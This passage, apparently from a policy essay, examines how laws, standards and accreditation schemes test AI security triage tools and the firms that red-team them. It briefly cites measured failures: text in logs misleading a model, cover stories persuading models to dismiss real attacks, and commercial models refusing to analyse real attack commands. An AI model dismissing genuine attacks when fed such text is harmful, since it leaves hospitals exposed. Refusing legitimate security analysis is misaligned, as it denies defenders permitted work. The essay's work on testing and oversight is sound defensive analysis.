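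The maker can choose the kind of outside assessment. In one kind, an assessor examines the product's design and a sample product. In another, the assessor audits the maker's whole quality system. A product can therefore undergo outside assessment without an independent team spending weeks attacking it.

The regulation's requirements include secure default settings, protection of data, security updates and regular security tests, but not a minimum detection rate. An antivirus program that missed half of all new malware could in principle comply if the program itself was well protected.

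The regulation bars makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Every maker knows that text in a log can mislead a language model, and nobody can fully prevent this attack, so the rule, taken literally, might keep all triage products built on language models off the market. But the regulation ties the requirement to the maker's risk assessment, so regulators may accept firm limits on what the model can do, such as a rule that the most serious alerts go straight to analysts.

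### Common Criteria and changing models

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, requires third-party adversarial testing. The vendor or sponsor writes a "security target", which defines the product's boundary and the security functions claimed for it. A licensed laboratory checks the design, tests those functions and tries to break them. A certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The process is usually voluntary, although some governments require it for products they buy.

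Each certificate covers a particular version and configuration of a product. When the vendor changes the product, it writes an analysis of the effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it can extend the certificate to the new version. After a major change, the laboratory must evaluate the product again. These rules apply to every component inside the certified boundary, including a machine-learning model.

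It is hard to tell in advance whether a model update is minor. A certifier who read only the vendor's description could easily have approved the kind of update that raised false alarms in Shire and Kim's experiment. Frequent updates make the problem worse. Sangfor can retrain its firewall within a day, far less time than a laboratory normally needs for an evaluation.

A vendor can avoid repeated evaluations by leaving the model outside the certified boundary. The certificate might then cover the product's login system, encryption and update mechanism, but not its decisions about alerts. This is legitimate if the security target makes the exclusion clear, so a buyer should read that document before relying on the certificate.

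The EU has had its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria, EUCC, since 2025. Its certificates can last up to five years. Over that period, a vendor of AI tools would have to get the model reassessed frequently, keep an increasingly outdated model, or accept a certificate that excludes the model.

### One triage product under all the rules

A hypothetical small European company sells hospitals software that triages security alerts. The software runs on each hospital's servers, where it collects and compares logs from many systems. A language model rented from another company reads the resulting alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless. The product cannot disable accounts or disconnect machines.

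| Instrument | Legal force for this product | Evidence the vendor would need | Adversarial or outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary guidance, in draft | Precision, recall and drift figures, a log of model changes, conditions for switching off autonomy | Encourages red teaming, without requiring an outsider |
| NIST's control overlays | Guidance in preparation, relevant mainly to US agencies | A record of the security controls in place | Not settled |
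| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | A threat analysis, security test results, repeated evaluations of the rented model, a list of limitations | Requires security tests, recommends independent testers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable standard | Policies, risk assessments, test plans and records, internal audits | Certification requires an outside audit of the company, but no set attack |
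| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but this product is probably not high-risk | None | None |
| prEN 18282 | Draft standard, optional for this product | A record of threats, vulnerabilities, countermeasures and tests | Includes adversarial and red-team testing |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law, mostly from December 2027 | A risk assessment, a list of software components, a process for fixing vulnerabilities, security updates | Requires regular security tests, and outside assessment in some cases |
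| Common Criteria | Voluntary certification | A security target, design documents, tests of the claimed functions | A laboratory attacks the product |

Only the Cyber Resilience Act would clearly impose binding requirements on the product. The product would probably be in class I because its main function is to collect and compare security logs. If suitable standards were not available by December 2027, the vendor would need an outside assessment.

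Small changes in purpose could alter these duties. If the product's core function became intrusion prevention, it would move to class II and always need outside assessment or certification. If hospitals used the product to rate how carefully individual nurses handled patient records, it could become high-risk under the AI Act. A version made exclusively for an army would be exempt from both laws. By contrast, switching to a cheaper language model that missed twice as many attacks would not change the product's class under either law.

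### Failures that no rule tests for

A vendor could assemble all the evidence in the table for a product that wrongly dismisses a third of real attacks. Researchers have measured several failures for which these standards and laws include no specific test.

| Measured failure | Closest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini models closed 31% to 44% of the attacks that detectors had found | NIST's advice to track precision and recall | A minimum result, or a common way to measure it |
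| Cover stories persuaded models to dismiss attacks | The draft European standard's definition of model evasion | An explicit test, and a duty that applies to ordinary security tools |
| Verdicts changed when the evidence appeared in a different order | The AI Act's requirement for consistent performance | Repeated runs with shuffled evidence, and coverage of tools that are not high-risk |
| An update to the underlying model caused many more false alarms | ETSI's recommendation to retest after major updates | A binding duty to retest, including after changes the vendor considers minor |
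| Summaries left out attacks that appeared in the logs | General testing requirements | A check of what the analyst actually reads |
| Commercial models refused to analyse real attack commands | NIST's advice on incident planning | A trial with realistic attack material before an emergency |

A Common Criteria laboratory could test for some of these failures only if the vendor's security target included the model's decisions. Contracts and sector-specific rules may require more than these general standards and laws.

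Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a fixed pass mark. Vendors could train their products on any official set of attacks, and real attackers would change their methods while the law stayed the same. A product could therefore be certified as meeting a legal minimum of 95% recall and still offer little protection.

A better rule would require vendors to test their tools by a common method and disclose the results. They could test on recent attacks they had not used in development, report recall together with the false-positive rate, and state how many attempts an adaptive attacker had. The AI Act sets a modest precedent by requiring providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy, although accuracy alone would be the wrong measure for security tools.

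Buyers can set requirements by contract without waiting for such a rule. The hospital's contract could make ETSI's recommendations binding by requiring independent testers, a new test after every model change and regular checks for drift. It could also require the test plan to include cover stories and shuffled evidence, and give the hospital the right to return to the previous version if the new one fails.

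## Who checks the testers?

A hospital that requires independent testing in its contract still has to find a tester it can trust. In 2026, CREST, an international non-profit body for cybersecurity companies, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began accrediting firms that test AI systems. By mid-November, nine firms held one of the two accreditations. Both schemes mainly check that a firm has suitable staff, methods and procedures. Finding out how many flaws a tester misses requires a more direct check, such as giving it a product with deliberately planted flaws.

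### The chain above a tester

Oversight of testers normally works in layers. A laboratory tests a product, or a certifier audits the company that makes it. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory or certifier, and accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another. Each layer follows standards published by two international organisations, ISO and IEC.

| Standard | Who follows it | What an assessor checks | What it leaves open |
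|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competence to carry out specific tests | Whether those tests are demanding |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Impartial and consistent decisions | Whether the certification rules include attacks |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisations that compare laboratories by giving them the same test item | Sound design and fair scoring of the comparison | Whether a given laboratory takes part |
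| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that audit companies' management of AI | Auditors' competence in AI | Whether a company's products resist attack |

The chain of accreditation and certification can be complete without anyone attacking a product. In November 2025, the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British company BSI, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). BSI could still certify the maker of an easily fooled triage model, because the certificate does not cover products.

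Accreditation gives some assurance because the accreditor can withdraw it. *Organisations under sanction* (2026), a public list that UKAS updates weekly, includes a testing laboratory that lost its accreditation on 6 October.

A laboratory's accreditation covers only specific tests, as IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025* explains, so a buyer should read the list that comes with the certificate. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026) for SolaSec, a security laboratory in Texas, lists 18 kinds of test, including web application penetration tests, phishing exercises and a red-team exercise, but none specific to AI. The certificate is therefore not evidence that SolaSec can test an AI firewall, though it may be able to. Other laboratories' lists may differ.

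ISO/IEC 17025 also suits measurements better than security verdicts. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) is a case study of TELIGENCIA Labs, an accredited laboratory in Tunisia, written partly by people who work there. An assessment had found that the laboratory checked its pass-or-fail results with a formula meant for numerical measurements and had no plan to take part in comparisons with other laboratories. Written rules about what counts as sufficient evidence later cut the number of ambiguous verdicts in one project from 40 of 41 to 2, with 37 inconclusive verdicts becoming passes. The study cannot show that the rules made the verdicts more accurate.

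Accreditation does not guarantee independence either. In June 2026, ANAB accredited an NVIDIA laboratory to inspect robots and other physical AI systems that companies develop with NVIDIA's Halos technology, according to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). The laboratory may be very competent, but NVIDIA supplies part of what it inspects.

Standards bodies have already supplemented ISO/IEC 17025 with competence requirements for laboratories that carry out Common Criteria security evaluations (ISO, 2021). Adversarial testing of AI could get a similar supplement once its methods settle. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

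### Accreditation for firms that attack AI

CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation is the closest match for a hospital that wants someone to attack its triage product. CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and standards of evidence, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. The standard covers the whole system around a model, including its data sources, memory and connected software. Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the first four accredited firms came from New Zealand, Singapore and the UK.

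A buyer could easily confuse this with CREST's AI-Enabled Penetration Testing accreditation, which covers firms that use AI to test ordinary systems and does not show whether they can test a client's AI. Ten companies received that accreditation in the first round, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reports that 69% of penetration-testing providers already use AI and that 85% expect clients to demand more openness about its use.

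The firms that CREST assesses also influence its standards. Its chief executive said the Security Testing of AI standard was a response to members whose clients wanted to know more about their AI testing credentials. CREST invites companies to join the working group that helps shape its AI standards. Practitioners know the work best, but they have an interest in a standard they can meet. CREST plans further requirements for the use of AI in security operations and incident response, which could eventually cover companies that run triage models for their clients.

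Singapore's scheme comes from a subsidiary of a government agency. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the agency's chief executive announced the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* describes checks on each firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

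AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) notes that each firm gets recognition only for particular kinds of testing, so a firm that is good at measuring unreliable answers may have no experience of evading a firewall. The AI Verify Foundation warns that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover later updates or risks from connecting a product to other companies' systems. Triage products change often and depend on such connections, so their buyers would need to ask in the contract for both to be assessed.

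OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists good and bad signs in companies that sell AI red teaming, but leaves the buyer to judge each company. It covers realistic threat models, rigour, tools and governance, and warns against superficial "jailbreak-only" services. Many buyers cannot tell whether a provider can test a real system or only runs a packaged set of prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. A hospital could ask each bidder how it would attack a security triage model that reads logs, and so identify bidders that misunderstand the job and propose only to make the model say something offensive.

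### What independence consists of

A competent tester can still have reasons to be lenient. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people involved in auditing AI systems. They warned that claims about audits are hard to verify, and recommended formally evaluating, and possibly accrediting, auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on research into audits in other fields, where companies have compromised auditors by selecting, paying or employing them, restricted their access, and used confidentiality agreements to hide the auditors' findings.

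A buyer can examine independence by asking five questions:

- Who pays the tester, and does the tester hope for more work from the same client?
- Who chooses the tester? If a weak product had a 20% chance of passing each of five laboratories' tests, a vendor that tried all five would have a 67% chance of at least one pass.
- What can the tester see? A tester with only a login may miss weaknesses that the logs or source code would reveal.
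- Who sets the scope? A vendor could exclude a weak part of the product, such as the summaries that analysts read.
- Who decides what to publish?

A tester can be independent in some ways but not others. METR, for example, took no money for investigating OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI had some control over the scope and the published report. Details about funding and control are therefore more informative than the label "independent".

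*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for audits of companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, led the work. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they use more non-public information and examine the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

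They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or sell testing or insurance services, so some of their employers could gain from more auditing. The proposals therefore deserve careful scrutiny, although many of the safeguards would also constrain those employers.

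### The audits Illinois will require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest makers of the most advanced models. California and New York have no such requirement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

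Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor must check whether the developer complied and assess its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise. The standard is whether the developer has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Much of the law concerns a framework that each developer writes for itself, covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal use of its models, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A developer with a modest framework might therefore pass its audit more easily.

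The law does not certify security products. A small company that builds a triage tool on a rented model would not need an audit, and the model's developer could pass its own audit even if cover stories routinely fooled the tool.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill's rules on auditors' pay and access, but was written before the bill became law. The table compares the Illinois rules with the proposals of Brundage and colleagues.

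| Question | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Disclosure of financial ties, and research into alternatives to payment by the audited company | The developer, but the fee cannot depend on the result and the auditor can have no other financial interest |
| Who chooses? | Standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor | The developer |
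| What access? | Secure access to models, records and staff, in proportion to the level of assurance | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Who sets the scope? | Auditors can choose their own measures and adjust the scope | The law sets the subject of the audit |
| Who may publish? | A summary or redacted version for the public, and full reports for the board and sometimes regulators | The law includes publication requirements |

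The main weakness in Illinois is that developers choose their own auditors. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid a harsh one. A public body could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and limiting how many years in a row each can audit the same developer.

### Direct checks on competence

Adding more overseers raises the question of who checks them. A test with known answers avoids this problem because it compares the tester's report with facts. For example, someone could plant 20 flaws in a copy of a product and count how many the tester finds.

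If the tester found 15 of the 20 planted flaws, its estimated recall would be 75%. The true figure could plausibly be from 53% to 89%, by the Wilson interval described earlier. One exercise can therefore expose a very poor tester but cannot rank two good ones. The organisers should also include a copy without the planted flaws to see whether the tester reports them anyway. They need new flaws each time because testers and the AI models they use may learn the old ones.

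A proficiency test gives several laboratories the same item and compares their results. It works best blind, when the laboratories think the item comes from an ordinary client. A laboratory that knows about the test can assign its best people and take extra time.

The formula that suited TELIGENCIA's pass-or-fail verdicts so badly would work well for attack success rates, which are numbers with a margin of error:

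Eₙ = (laboratory's result − reference result) ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ and U₂ are the margins of error of the two results, normally at about 95% confidence. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Suppose the organisers have established through careful repeated testing that attacks on a fixed version of an AI firewall succeed 20% of the time, give or take 4 percentage points. A laboratory reports 32%, give or take 8. Its score is 12 ÷ √(64 + 16), or about 1.3, so the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The laboratory might be using an LLM judge that counts failed attacks as successes.

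A product in real use has an unknown number of flaws, but a second team can help to estimate it. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and another, working separately, finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, its 24 are 40% of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so about 18 of the estimated 60 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. A standard calculation gives a range of about 42 to 75 flaws in total, so up to 33 could remain unseen.

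The method can also show that planted flaws were too easy to find. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24 flaws, which suggests a recall of 50%. If that team also found 75% of a set of planted flaws, the planted flaws were probably easier to find than the real ones.

The estimate is reliable only if the teams find flaws independently. If both teams use the same scanner, they will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the product still has 60 flaws and the teams still find 30 and 24, but now 20 are in common. The estimated total falls to 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36. The teams have found 34 different flaws, so only two seem to remain, but there are actually 26.

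When two teams use the same scanner, the overlap between their findings can look normal and still give a misleading estimate. If the product has 120 flaws and the scanner can detect only 60 of them, one team could again report 30 flaws and the other 24, with 12 in common. The estimated total would still be 60, omitting the 60 flaws that the scanner cannot detect. Two teams that use different software but run it on the same language model may also miss many of the same flaws.

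The estimate can also be far too high. This happens when one team concentrates on the login system and the other on the AI model, so that they find few of the same flaws, or when they describe a shared flaw so differently that nobody recognises the match. A buyer who commissions two teams should therefore give them the same scope and different tools, and have someone else match their findings.

Publishing raw evidence allows outsiders to check a tester's work. Another researcher could use the attacks, replies, logs and software versions to relabel a sample and recalculate the success rate, much as Erez and colleagues did for Garak. Participants in CSET's workshop wanted more transparency about red teaming, though CSET accepts that companies have security and commercial reasons to withhold details. Published attacks could help criminals and would spoil a held-out test set. A tester could instead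 give the full evidence to a second laboratory at once and publish it after the vendor has fixed the flaws. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the files on the first day, so that nobody could alter them unnoticed before publication.

### Should accreditation be compulsory?

Voluntary accreditation schemes tend to attract testers who expect to pass. A law that allowed only accredited firms to carry out certain tests would also apply to weak testers, and would help buyers who cannot judge a red team's competence themselves. The main objections are that it would entrench immature methods and favour large firms.

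The worry about methods is justified because AI red teaming still lacks agreed best practices. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* also warns that certification standards could be too static for a fast-changing field. For example, if an accreditor had required a fixed list of direct commands in 2024, it would now be approving tests that almost any triage product can pass.

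Accreditors could avoid much of this by judging results instead of methods. A firm would have to find enough planted flaws in a blind test, by whatever means it liked, and the organisers could add new kinds of attack every year. Singapore's 12-month limit is also sensible, since it forces firms to show they have kept up. But somebody would still have to choose which flaws to plant, and firms would prepare for the kinds that usually appear.

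The effect of accreditation on small firms depends largely on its cost. If it cost £50,000 a year, a firm with ten clients would have to recover £5,000 from each, while a firm with 500 clients would have to recover £100. Small firms are a large part of this market. Among the AI security providers surveyed for the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, 32% were micro businesses, 28% were small and 30% were large. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that traditional auditors, standards work and venture capital are already shaping algorithmic auditing.

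Free accreditation spares firms the fee, but they still have to commit staff time. Only one of the first five firms accredited in Singapore, PwC Singapore, belongs to a big accounting network, which suggests that an accreditation scheme need not exclude other firms. Blind tests could help a small, skilled team show that it finds more flaws than a famous competitor. But Singapore's checks on financial sustainability and track record could still count against a new firm.

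A general accreditation requirement would be premature while only four firms hold a relevant accreditation. They could not test every AI security product on the market, and rushing to approve more firms would encourage the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues warn about. A better first step would be to require testers of products for hospitals, power companies and other critical services to take part in regular blind tests and publish their scores. Buyers would immediately get evidence of testers' competence, and regulators could later use the scores to set the standard for accreditation.
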